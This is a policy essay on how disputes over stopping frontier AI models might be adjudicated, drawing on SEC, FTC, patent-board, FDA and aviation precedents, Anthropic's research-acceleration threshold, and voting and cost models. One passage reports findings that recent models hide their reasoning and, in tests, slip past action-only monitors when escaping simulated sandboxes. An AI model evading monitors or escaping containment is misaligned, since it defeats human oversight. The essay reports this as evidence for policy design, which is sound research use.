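The SEC has largely stopped using its in-house judges for contested cases since Jarkesy's victory in 2024. According to *Staff Gone Rogue* (Morgan and Zaccaro, 2025), it was news a year later that one of them was presiding over a contested case.

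### The FTC's twenty-year winning streak

FTC commissioners vote to bring a case when they find "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law. An administrative law judge holds the trial, and the commissioners then decide the case again without deferring to the judge. Richard Posner, later a federal appeals judge, wrote in 1969 that it was too much to expect ordinary people to judge impartially the cases they had started.

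Joshua Wright (2015), in *Section 5 Revisited*, a speech he gave while he was a commissioner, said that in nearly twenty years the Commission had sided with its staff every time it reviewed a judge's decision. He said this made the outcomes more predictable than those of bank robbery prosecutions. The commissioners had upheld every ruling for the staff and reversed every ruling against them.

This is stronger evidence than the SEC's 90%, because the commissioners were reviewing cases that someone else had already tried. Careful selection of cases could explain why most judges found for the staff, but it less easily explains why the commissioners thought every judge who disagreed with the staff was wrong.

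Appeals courts reversed the FTC's decisions four times as often as they reversed antitrust decisions by federal trial judges, according to a 2012 paper by Wright and Angela Diveley. Wright used this figure to answer the possible reply that the FTC simply has "an uncanny knack for picking cases". If it did, he argued, its decisions should hold up on appeal.

In *Administrative Litigation at the FTC*, fellow commissioner Ohlhausen examined all 145 in-house cases that the Commission decided between January 1977 and July 2016. She agreed that recent commissioners had nearly always found against the company, in 11 of 12 cases in the last decade of that period. But over the whole period the Commission dismissed 29% of the cases in which it ruled on liability, and 40% of the antitrust complaints. Appeals courts upheld only half of its liability findings from 1987 to 1996, but every one that companies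 appealed from 2007 onwards. Ohlhausen thought the FTC had probably learned to choose better cases.

Both commissioners could be right about the years they counted, and Ohlhausen warned that a dozen recent cases were too few to support firm conclusions. The FTC's record on appeal later worsened. In 2018 an appeals court threw out an order against LabMD, a medical laboratory that the FTC had accused of careless data security. The commissioners had overruled their own judge in that case. In 2021 another appeals court threw out an FTC order against the retailer 1-800 Contacts.

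Ohlhausen also tested Posner's worry directly. Cases used to take so long that in 72% of them, the commissioners who had authorised the complaint no longer formed a majority by the time of the decision. If people defend their own accusations, the Commission should have dismissed fewer cases when the same majority was still in place. It dismissed slightly more, 33% against 27%. The difference is two or three cases, and Ohlhausen attributes part of it to cases the Commission dropped soon after filing, for instance because the law had changed. The results show no sign that commissioners defended their own accusations, but the numbers are too small to rule it out.

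Because FTC cases used to take so long, many companies happened to be judged by different commissioners from those who had accused them. In the last decade of her data the process sped up, and the same majority both brought and decided 90% of cases. A dispute over a frontier model has to end within weeks, so the Secretary who accused Harrier would almost always still be in office to judge it.

### Illumina and Grail

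Illumina makes most of the machines that laboratories use to read DNA. In 2020 it agreed to buy Grail, which was developing a blood test for many kinds of cancer. Grail's rivals needed Illumina's machines too, and the FTC's commissioners feared that Illumina would raise the rivals' costs or hold back its best technology. They voted to challenge the deal in March 2021. Illumina bought Grail that August anyway, and offered every rival a 12-year supply contract on the same terms as Grail's.

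The FTC's judge, Michael Chappell, heard the witnesses and in September 2022 dismissed the case against Illumina's purchase of Grail. He found that the staff had not shown that the deal was likely to harm competition, partly because of the supply contracts Illumina had offered Grail's rivals. Seven months later the commissioners unanimously reversed him and ordered Illumina to sell Grail. Two of the four who took part had also voted to bring the case.

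In December 2023 the Fifth Circuit found enough evidence to support the FTC's main factual conclusions. But it held that the FTC had wrongly required Illumina to prove that its supply contracts would remove the harm completely, when Illumina needed only to show that the contracts weakened the FTC's case. The court vacated the order and sent the case back. Two days later Illumina, which was also under a European order to divest Grail, announced that it would do so. The FTC therefore never decided the case under the correct test.

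Critics of the FTC can point out that the commissioners overruled Chappell, the only one who had watched the witnesses testify, and then made a legal error in their own favour. Its defenders can reply that an outside court found the commissioners' reading of the evidence reasonable. Neither point shows whether Chappell or the commissioners were right about the merger.

An AI regulator could easily repeat this legal error. Harrier's filter, like Illumina's contracts, is meant to address a danger that everyone agrees would exist without it. A Secretary could require the filter to remove the risk entirely, or only to reduce it enough to undermine the case for a stop order. No developer could meet the stricter test today, so a tribunal that applied it would rule for the government every time, even if its members were scrupulously honest.

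### Control over the patent judges

Since 2012 anyone accused of infringing a patent has been able to ask the Patent Trial and Appeal Board to cancel it. Three administrative patent judges normally hear the case. Before *Arthrex*, the director of the Patent and Trademark Office could not reverse their decisions but could influence which judges heard a case.

In 2014, the retailer Target asked to combine a second challenge to a maternity-clothing patent with one already under way. A five-judge panel of the patent office's appeals board refused by three votes to two. The board then added two judges, and Target won by four votes to three without any of the original judges having to change their vote. When a federal appeals judge asked in 2015 whether the office reconfigured panels to get the result it wanted, its lawyer said yes. Two judges on the same court later questioned the practice in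 writing, in a case where two added judges had turned a two-to-one decision into a three-to-two decision the other way. Every judge on the board knew the office could enlarge panels, though it rarely did.

Since *Arthrex* in 2021, directors have been able to reverse the judges openly, but they have rarely done so. By the end of 2022, losing parties had filed more than 200 requests for review, and the office had granted fewer than one in ten. Arthrex itself asked for a review, but the acting head of the office refused, so winning the constitutional case did not save the company's patent. Directors have also reviewed cases without being asked, mostly to set policy for later ones.

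An agency head may rarely reverse the judges because the head respects their decisions, or because the judges write what the head wants. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, asked the judges about this. In its 2022 survey, three-quarters of the patent judges said that oversight by directors and the board's managers had affected their independence, and nearly a quarter called the effect large. Managers had been commenting on the judges' draft decisions. The comments were officially optional, but some judges felt they had to accept them.

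The office must accept a challenge before the board hears it, and the biggest change was in who makes that decision. Directors had left it to the judges, who accepted about two-thirds of petitions in 2024. In March 2025 the acting director, Coke Morgan Stewart, took over deciding whether to refuse petitions for reasons other than their merits. Stewart refused some partly because the patent had been in force for years and its owner had come to rely on it. In October the new director, John Squires, took over the whole decision. By late 2025 the office was turning most petitions away.

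Squires had a reasonable argument. Judges who accept a challenge create work for themselves, which looks self-interested, and Congress gave the decision to the director. But the director usually announced the result in a short notice without detailed reasons, and the statute bars appeals. When Motorola Solutions asked a federal appeals court to step in over one refusal, the court declined.

The board's final decisions alone can't show whether it is fair, because the director's refusals to accept cases might decide most disputes even if the judges treated every accepted case exactly as before.

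A Secretary of Commerce would have the same control over an AI panel, since the panel could rule only on orders the Secretary chose to issue. If the Secretary quietly cleared one company's model and stopped a similar model from another, the panel would see only the order stopping the second. Congress could require the Secretary to publish clearances too, along with the test results behind them.

### What better evidence would look like

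Agencies could learn far more about their tribunals than they do, mostly by recording things before a case begins.

The most useful record would be the prosecutors' own estimate, written before they file a case, of the chance that a neutral judge would rule for them. The agency could seal the estimate until the case ended. If the estimates for a group of cases averaged 60% and the in-house judges ruled for the prosecutors in 95% of them, that would be strong evidence that the judges favored the agency. These estimates would supply the information that Velikonja could not get. Staff might skew them once they knew how researchers would use them, so someone outside the prosecution team should also estimate the chance for each case.

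Assigning cases to judges at random also helps, because each judge should get a similar mixture over time, which lets the agency compare them. Randomly dividing cases between the agency's own judges and a federal court would be better still, but no agency is likely to give up its choice of forum for an experiment.

Researchers could also give retired judges the files from closed cases, without telling them the outcome, and see how often they agree. This would have been worth doing in Illumina, where two sets of officials read the same record and reached opposite conclusions. The retired judges would have to decide without seeing the witnesses, as the commissioners did.

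Reversal rates on appeal, which Wright emphasised, are easier to collect but harder to interpret, because losing parties choose which cases to appeal and courts defer to an agency's findings of fact. A tribunal could therefore misjudge close evidence for years without being reversed, and then be reversed for a mistake about the law.

### A regulator with five companies and two cases a year

None of the statistical methods would work well for frontier AI. Suppose an AI tribunal decides two disputes a year, and after ten years the government has won 18 of 20. Even if those cases were a representative sample, the record would be consistent with a true government win rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The models in the early cases would be obsolete long before anyone could tell a biased tribunal from a fair one.

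Congress would therefore have to rely on procedure and on people reading individual decisions closely. A congressional committee or a law professor could read twenty published decisions in full, but close reading works only if the decisions contain the evidence, including whatever the Secretary rejected.

Settlements would be a bigger problem than at the SEC. Wright complained that companies settle with the FTC because fighting is costly and the process favours the agency, and that the settlements then become the main guide to what the law means. There are about five frontier developers, and each has to deal with the same officials over its next model, so most disputes may end as Anthropic's did in June. The government should at least have to publish what the developer agreed to change and the danger the change was meant to remove.

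A small field also makes it harder to keep the accusers and the judges apart. The SEC could staff both its enforcement division and its adjudication group from the many securities lawyers available. But few people can assess whether a jailbreak gives attackers real help, so the department's testers and the adjudicator's advisers may be former colleagues or even share an office. Congress could require the adjudicator's experts to come from another agency, such as a national laboratory, and to publicly log their communications with the department about pending cases.

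## Who gets technical safety questions right

Separating Harrier's accusers from its judges can make a tribunal fair, but it won't make the rulings more accurate if the judges can't tell a good test from a bad one. The 2026 arguments over Anthropic's own safety thresholds are a fair guide to the evidence those judges would face. Specialists saw far more of that evidence than a court usually would, and they still disagreed about what it meant.

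### Whether Anthropic had crossed its own line

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, since models that help build their successors could bring dangerous abilities sooner than anyone has prepared for. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the threshold applies when the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have at the earlier pace. It must also be plausible that AI, and not just extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

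In August Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, read a private version of the same report. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

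An adjudicator would therefore have found that the two sides nearly agreed on both the number and the danger. They disagreed about how to describe an estimate of 1.97 when the threshold is 2, a 1.5% gap that is many times smaller than the estimate's uncertainty.

METR's review was part of a wider assessment, for which its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Their main analysis put progress since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate. Changing their assumptions about the difficulty of the test tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. The estimate fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Most of the team settled on roughly double, partly because of evidence that Anthropic did not let them publish. METR acknowledged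 in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

On 9 November Anthropic published its assessment that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day it declared that the company had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought the company had already met the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

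Counting expectations makes sense, because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them. But no test can check an expectation, so an adjudicator would have to judge the forecasters, and good forecasters have recently been wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

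Under the July FRONTIER Act, faster research would not itself justify a stop order. A Secretary could still cite it as a reason to think a developer's next model will be dangerous, but would then be defending a prediction that depends on another prediction.

### Biology and oversight

AI models already beat experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, so an agency that relied on those tests might conclude that a model would help an amateur make a virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to work through tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading AI models without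 safety filters, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Four people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five without it.

Any developer would lead its brief with those two numbers, and the agency would turn to the other results. Participants with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. They succeeded at growing cells 69% of the time, against 55% for the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

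Both briefs would be accurate. So few people finished that the main result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the chance of success by three-quarters to AI raising it more than two and a half times. A judge could easily mistake the lack of a significant effect for proof that AI has no effect. The models are also more than a year old, and the trial covered novices, not trained biologists with bad intentions.

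Holding developers to their own published thresholds would not avoid these arguments, because developers change those thresholds. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes since the previous report to the company's thresholds for both AI research and novel biological and chemical weapons.

Some disputes would not need a scientist. Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months, until April 2026, its filters against biological weapons did not run on 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anyone with access to the logs could establish that, so a lawyer who knew which records to demand might handle such a dispute better than a virologist without that knowledge.

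Evidence about safeguards may also be getting worse. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, written for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that recent models more often solve hard problems without showing their reasoning and, when testers told them to escape weak simulated sandboxes, more often slipped past a monitor that saw only their actions. A developer that defends its internal use of a model by promising to notice any misbehaviour would need recent evidence that it can, and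 an adjudicator would need to know why last year's evidence might no longer be good enough.

### The aspartame board

Scientists seem the obvious choice to weigh such evidence, and the FDA once asked three of them to judge the sweetener aspartame. The agency had approved it in 1974 for the drug company G.D. Searle. John Olney, a brain researcher, and James Turner, a consumer lawyer, objected, and the FDA suspended the approval in 1975 after finding problems in Searle's research. The parties agreed to a public board of inquiry instead of a trial-type hearing, in which the outside scientists on the board would question the witnesses themselves.

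The board, made up of a neuroanatomist, a neuropathologist and a nutrition researcher, sat in early 1980. They rejected Olney's argument that aspartame would damage people's brains the way large doses of related substances damage young animals' brains. But they could not rule out from Searle's rat studies that aspartame caused brain tumours, and that autumn they recommended keeping it off the market pending more research.

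Arthur Hull Hayes, the FDA's new Commissioner, overruled the board in July 1981. Much of the disagreement was over how often untreated rats of the same strain develop brain tumours, because a given number of tumours is less alarming when this background rate is high. Hayes thought the board had set the rate too low. A Japanese rat study that the board had not seen also supported him.

He was probably right about brain tumours. American researchers who followed nearly half a million people reported in 2006 that those who consumed more aspartame had no higher risk of brain cancer. In 2023 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified aspartame as possibly carcinogenic, but the evidence it relied on was limited and concerned liver cancer.

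That doesn't make the board's decision a bad one. The law required Searle to show that aspartame was safe, and the board thought the evidence available in 1980 left a real doubt. Hayes had better evidence by 1981. An agency head can seek new evidence, while a panel that has closed its record usually cannot. People trusted his decision less after he took consulting work from a public relations firm that had Searle as a client.

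The FDA convened another such board over Depo-Provera, an injectable contraceptive it had refused to approve. In 1984 the board's three members agreed that the manufacturer had not shown the drug to be safe enough. The agency approved it in 1992, after new studies, and later added a warning about bone loss. In both cases the scientists wanted more evidence and the product eventually reached the market. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but scientists asked whether a company has proved its product safe will often find gaps in the evidence. The safety evidence for every frontier model has gaps, so under a licensing law a panel like these might reject nearly every model unless Congress told it how much doubt to tolerate.

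### Kantrowitz's science court

Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist who ran an industrial research laboratory, argued in *Proposal for an Institution for Scientific Judgment* (1967) for a body that would rule on disputed scientific facts and leave policy to elected officials. A presidential task force worked out the details of this "science court" in 1976.

Each side would appoint a case manager to write down the factual claims its case depended on. The opposing manager would accept or challenge each one. The two managers would try to reword the challenged claims until both could accept them. Only the claims still in dispute would go to the judges, after cross-examination. The judges would be distinguished scientists from neighbouring fields, who could follow the argument but had no position in it.

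In the Harrier case, the developer might accept the agency's statement that testers got past the filter 3 times in 200 attempts but challenge its claim that 40 criminal groups would use the model. Even if the judges never ruled, everyone would know within the first week that the case depended on the estimate of 40 groups.

Critics such as the physicist Barry Casper and the sociologist Dorothy Nelkin doubted that anyone could separate facts from values neatly. Somebody has to choose which facts the court considers, and that choice can favour one side. The public might also take a ruling on the facts as a ruling on what to do. The choice of facts became a problem in Minnesota in 1977, when the governor proposed a science court to settle farmers' fears about the health effects of a high-voltage power line. The farmers also wanted it to consider whether the line was needed. The two sides never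 agreed on terms, and the court never sat. The federal government has never held a science court either.

The Anthropic dispute suggests that the critics had a valid objection to Kantrowitz's procedure, but not one that defeats it. METR's answer to whether AI has doubled the pace of research ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on technical choices that reasonable people disagree about, even though the question sounds factual. The procedure would at least have forced both sides to write those choices down. In the aspartame dispute, it would also have let Hayes and the board argue about the background tumour rate before the board ruled instead of afterwards.

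### How judges handle the science

Federal judges usually learn the science from experts whom the parties hire and pay. Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence also lets a judge appoint a neutral expert, whom both sides may question, but few judges do. When Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging of the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, surveyed federal trial judges for *Court-Appointed Experts* (1993), only about one in five had ever appointed one. The judges mostly preferred to let the parties present their own cases, and some said they had trouble finding neutral experts or had noticed the need too late.

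The most ambitious use of such experts went well. In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer, who was managing thousands of lawsuits over silicone breast implants, appointed four scientists to review the evidence that the implants caused immune system diseases. Juries had already awarded millions of dollars to some women with such diseases. In late 1998 the scientists reported that the research did not support a link, and the Institute of Medicine reached the same conclusion the next year. But the review took two years, and the plaintiffs complained that one of the scientists had financial dealings with a manufacturer during that time. Neutral experts would be at least as hard to find in a field as small as frontier AI.

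The mifepristone litigation went much worse. In November 2022 doctors and medical groups opposed to abortion sued to overturn the FDA's 2000 approval of mifepristone, a drug used for abortions. Matthew Kacsmaryk, a federal trial judge in Texas, suspended the approval in April 2023. He relied partly on two studies of emergency-room visits and an analysis of 98 anonymous blog posts by women who had taken the drug. In February 2024 the publisher of the emergency-room studies retracted them, citing undisclosed conflicts of interest and flaws in the analysis, though the researchers dispute this. On the day of Kacsmaryk's order, another federal judge, in Washington State, ordered the FDA not to reduce access to the drug in 17 states and the District of Columbia.

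After the Supreme Court put Kacsmaryk's order on hold, the Fifth Circuit rejected part of his ruling but agreed that the FDA should not have relaxed several safety conditions at once in 2016 without considering their combined effect. In June 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously threw out the case because the challengers had no standing to sue, without ruling on whether the drug was safe. A judge with no medical training can make the Fifth Circuit's criticism, fair or not, by comparing what the agency did with what it examined. Kacsmaryk went wrong when he tried to judge the quality of emergency-room studies, which takes a different skill.

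Courts normally defer to agencies, so most judges don't have to settle technical questions themselves. Anthropic's draft bill would instead require every judge who heard a case to decide afresh how dangerous the model was. If Congress took that route, it could require the judge to appoint neutral experts at the start of a case, paid from public funds.

### How sure the decider has to be

Even a perfect reading of the evidence leaves some doubt, so the right decision depends on what each mistake would cost. Suppose Harrier's developer builds a second model, Kestrel, that is unusually good at biology. If the government blocks Kestrel and the model was safe, the public and the developer lose $0.3 billion. If the government allows the release and the model was dangerous, someone uses it to do $30 billion of damage. Write *p* for the chance that Kestrel is dangerous. The expected cost of blocking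 it is (1 − *p*) × $0.3 billion, and the expected cost of releasing it is *p* × $30 billion. Blocking it has the lower expected cost when *p* is above 0.3 ÷ 30.3, or about 1%.

Courts in ordinary civil suits ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true, which treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad. A judge who applied that standard to Kestrel and thought the chance of danger was 40% would allow the release, accepting an expected loss of $12 billion to avoid one of $0.18 billion.

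Congress can fix this by keeping the familiar standard and changing what the agency has to prove. It could require the agency to show that, more likely than not, the chance of a catastrophe is above 1%. The developer would still get a real hearing on the evidence, and nobody would have to claim that a disaster was probable.

The 1% threshold depends heavily on the invented costs. If Kestrel would speed up the development of valuable medicines, so that a wrongful stop cost $3 billion, the threshold would rise to about 9%. If criminals could do four-fifths of the damage with a rival's model, stopping Kestrel would prevent only $6 billion of damage, and the threshold would be nearly 5%. For a one-month pause that cost $30 million, the threshold would be only 0.1%, provided that testers could find the answer within the month. The low threshold for a short pause is a good argument for letting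 someone stop a release quickly and examine it properly afterwards.

Nobody can measure a 1% chance of something that has never happened, and two careful teams might estimate the same risk at 0.3% and 3%. A 1% threshold might also catch almost every capable model. Anthropic made a similar argument in June about a rule against narrow jailbreaks.

### Whether three heads are better

A panel can be right more often than a single decider even if none of its members is better than that decider. If three members are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, all three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7³) and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With five such members, the majority is right 83.7% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out this result in 1785.

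Majority voting is not always the best way to use the extra opinions, though. Suppose one biology model in 20 is dangerous, the costs are the same as Kestrel's, and each member correctly judges 70% of dangerous models and 70% of safe ones.

| Rule | Dangerous models released | Safe models stopped | Average cost per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 100% | 0% | $1,500 million |
| One member decides | 30% | 30% | $536 million |
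| Majority of three | 21.6% | 21.6% | $386 million |
| Stop everything | 0% | 100% | $285 million |
| Stop if any of the three objects | 2.7% | 65.7% | $228 million |

Because wrongful releases cost so much, the majority rule does worse than stopping everything, and a rule that lets any one member stop the release does best. If only one model in 100 is dangerous, the majority rule does better than the single-objector rule, costing $129 million per model instead of $203 million. Choosing a voting rule therefore means deciding how many safe models to block for each dangerous one caught, and Congress should make that choice in the statute instead of leaving it to the panel.

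These figures assume that the members err independently, and in a small field they often won't. If all three rely on the same flawed briefing in half of their cases, and so vote alike in those, the majority is right only 74.2% of the time. On questions where most specialists share a mistaken view, a panel does worse than a single specialist. If each member has only a 45% chance of being right, the majority has a 42.5% chance. Something like this might have happened if an agency had asked three leading researchers in early 2026 how much AI would speed up research that year, since well-informed people expected far less speedup than METR later found.

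Recruiting more members from the same five companies would not stop a panel's members from making the same mistakes. If two specialists are each right 70% of the time, an outsider is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 74.2% of the time.

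## How long a dispute takes and what evidence can be seen

A panel can judge Harrier well only if it has time to rerun the tests and can see the evidence. A stop order makes both harder, because the developer usually loses sales during the dispute and officials may not want to show the developer everything they know. Suppose that on day 0 the developer receives an order from the Secretary of Commerce to take Harrier off the market.

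### The calendar in Section 8

Under the July FRONTIER Act, the order takes effect when the developer receives it. It must include a timeline for compliance, but the bill sets no minimum, so the Secretary could allow as little as the ninety minutes Anthropic had in June.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the developer has until day 10 to apply for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. A developer that applies on the last day gets a decision by day 40. In that case the provisional order lapses on day 45, and the Secretary has to issue any final order by then, because a final order can only replace a provisional one that is still in force. A developer that applies on day 1 gets a decision by day 31, and the provisional order lapses a week later. Applying on day 1 instead of day 10 therefore ends the provisional order at most seven days sooner and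 leaves the developer nine fewer days to prepare.

If the Secretary has not ruled on the application by day 45, the order lapses, no final order can follow, and the Secretary cannot start again on the same facts. That is a strong reason to keep to the timetable, but a dangerous model could return because a hearing overran.

The developer can also ask the Secretary at any time to lift the order, and the Secretary must answer in writing within 14 days. If the developer can fix the problem quickly, for instance with a stricter filter, such a request will probably work better than a hearing.

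If the Secretary issues a final order on day 45 and the developer sues the next day, the judge has to set a schedule by day 56, and the order lapses on day 135. Section 8 lets a judge pause a final order only after finding it arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, so the usual test for a stay would not apply. Read literally, this requires the developer to win the case before it can get a pause.

The Secretary can also renew the order on day 135 with a new finding, which counts as a new final order. A developer that had just discredited the old forecast might then have to challenge a different one. If the Secretary let the order lapse instead, a court could probably still decide the lawsuit. The D.C. Circuit's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S.* (2014) applied a rule of thumb that agency actions lasting less than two years are too short to litigate fully. A court may rule on such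 an action after it has expired if the same company could reasonably expect to face another. But the rule would not help a developer whose provisional order lapsed with no final order after it, because Section 8 bars ordinary court challenges to provisional orders.

The Center for American Progress also wants the executive branch to have temporary power to restrict models, but with mandatory disclosures, access to courts and congressional overrides. Section 8 provides many of these disclosures, though the courts have to wait up to six weeks.

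### Emergency aviation appeals

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can immediately revoke a pilot's certificate if it finds an emergency. The pilot can appeal to a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

The pilot must surrender the certificate at once, according to the NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals*. The pilot then has two days to ask the NTSB to review whether there is an emergency, and the NTSB rules within five days. An appeal against the revocation itself is due within 10 days. The hearing, which typically lasts a day or two, must finish within 30 days of the appeal, and Congress gave the board 60 days from the appeal to reach a final decision. On Harrier's calendar, someone outside the department would rule on the emergency by day 7, the hearing would end by day 40, and the final decision would come by day 70.

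That is slower than Section 8 at the end but much faster at the start. The early ruling matters because the FAA's emergency label determines whether the pilot can fly during the appeal. In a routine case, a timely appeal postpones the FAA's order until the final decision, as the NTSB's *How to file an Appeal* explains, but in an emergency case the pilot stays on the ground. Under Section 8, nobody outside the department checks the Secretary's view that a danger is imminent until a court reviews a final order.

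The aviation check was weak in practice, at least in its early days. Congress created it in April 2000 in a law named after Bob Hoover, an air-show pilot the FAA had grounded. AVweb's *The “Hoover Dam”* reported that none of the first 24 applicants got a stay. Judges then assumed that the FAA's allegations were true and asked only whether they would amount to an emergency. A judge who did the same for Harrier would have to assume that 40 criminal groups were waiting to use it, and would almost never lift an order. An AI statute could instead require the judge to check whether the department has real evidence for the one or two facts the emergency depends on.

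The judge's ruling on the emergency is final. The NTSB explained in *Practice and procedures* (2003) that fitting another layer of review into the time Congress allowed would be difficult, if possible at all. Pilots can still challenge the emergency finding directly in a federal appeals court, as the Ninth Circuit described in *Tur v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1993). Harrier's developer could not challenge a provisional order this way.

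The board can overrule the judge on the revocation itself. Judge Carlos Bea of the Ninth Circuit described how this happened to Melissa Andrzejewski, a 22-year-old commercial pilot. The FAA revoked her licence without a hearing, an administrative law judge heard the evidence and reversed the FAA, and the board then reversed the judge. A two-layer tribunal could switch Harrier off, on and off again in ten weeks, which might be worse for its customers than a continuous ban.

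Pilots can waive the deadlines if they want more time to prepare. It makes sense to give that choice to the side that loses money while it waits. Harrier's developer might accept an extra month if it needed to rerun the department's tests. If the department could extend the case, it would have little reason to hurry.

### Asking a court before the model stops

Under Anthropic's draft bill, day 0 would be the day the Commerce Department filed its petition, and Harrier would stay on sale until a judge acted. The FRONTIER Act's June draft would have let a state or federal attorney general go to court if a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. By July the sponsors had given the power to the Secretary.

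A court can act within hours. The federal rules let a judge issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if sworn facts show that immediate and irreparable harm would occur before the other side could be heard. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for up to 14 more. Unless the developer agrees to wait longer, it gets a hearing by about day 28. After that, the judge can issue a preliminary injunction that lasts until the trial, which may be a year away. Unlike Section 8 orders, the injunction doesn't expire after 90 days.

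The public bears the risk until the judge acts, and the size of that risk depends on how the developer distributes the model. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone will use Harrier to cause a billion-dollar outage within a year, spread evenly over the year. If customers reach Harrier only through the developer's own servers, a three-day wait for a judge adds a risk of about 0.08%. The true figure may be higher, since criminals who heard about the petition would hurry. If the developer is about to publish the weights, the public avoids the 10% risk only if a judge acts that afternoon. Congress could reasonably let the Secretary block the publication of weights without going to court, but require a petition for models that the developer can still switch off.

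The developer bears the cost if the judge's order proves wrongful. A private party that obtains a restraining order normally has to post a bond to compensate the other side for a wrongful order, but the federal government is exempt. Section 8 provides no compensation either.

A final ruling takes longer than a restraining order, but the Supreme Court can rule quickly after a lower court has dealt with most of the issues. In April 2024, Congress passed a law that effectively required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the US market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). The D.C. Circuit took about seven months to uphold it. The Supreme Court heard the case on 10 January 2025 and ruled against TikTok, 9–0, on 17 January, according to SCOTUSblog's *TikTok, Inc. v. Garland*. The law took effect two days later.

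In his separate opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), Justice Neil Gorsuch noted that the justices had had "a fortnight" to resolve the case and called his observations tentative. TikTok could keep operating during the litigation because Congress had delayed the ban by about nine months. A judge deciding whether Harrier could cause a disaster next week would not have such a delay.

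### The panel and the Secretary

In the combined design, the Secretary issues the emergency order and a panel finds the facts in time for the Secretary to decide whether to keep the order. A workable schedule might give the department three days to hand over its evidence. One panel member would rule on the emergency by day 7, the two sides would agree on a list of disputed facts by day 10, and the panel would report by day 30. The Secretary would then have two weeks to accept the findings or explain in writing why not.

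Congress would also have to decide what happens if the panel is late. A chemical-plant security law that lapsed in 2023 offers a compromise. According to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile, an emergency order ended automatically if the government had not finished reviewing a challenge within 30 days, unless the Secretary stated in writing that the imminent threat continued. A similar clause would stop a dangerous model from returning just because the review ran late, though Congress should limit how often a Secretary can use it.

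| Route | Harrier during the dispute | First ruling from outside the department | Who bears the cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 8 | Off the market from day 0, for up to 45 days or, with one final order, 135 | A judge, only after a final order | The developer |
| Tribunal on the aviation model | Off the market from day 0 unless a judge finds no emergency | By day 7 | The developer, for a week or for up to 70 days |
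| Court petition | On sale until a judge acts, then off | Day 0 or soon after | The public until the judge acts, then the developer |
| Panel and Secretary | Off the market from day 0 | By day 7 on the emergency and day 30 on the facts | The developer, for about six weeks |

The last column covers wrongful stops and the delay in stopping a dangerous model. In every row, the public also bears the harm if the decider wrongly puts Harrier back on sale.

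### How fast models go out of date

Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and published its risk assessment of Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, 153 days later. If Harrier were its developer's best model for the same length of time, an interruption like the 18 days in June would take up 12% of that period. A 45-day provisional order would take up 29%, a 70-day dispute patterned on aviation 46%, and a provisional order followed by one final order 88%. A developer that sued after the final order might therefore win the right to sell a model that few customers still wanted.

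These shares may grow. METR's best estimate was that AI research at Anthropic now moves about twice as fast as it did a year ago. If the same is true of a leading lab and its rivals, a 45-day stop now would set the lab back relative to them about as much as a 90-day stop would have a year ago.

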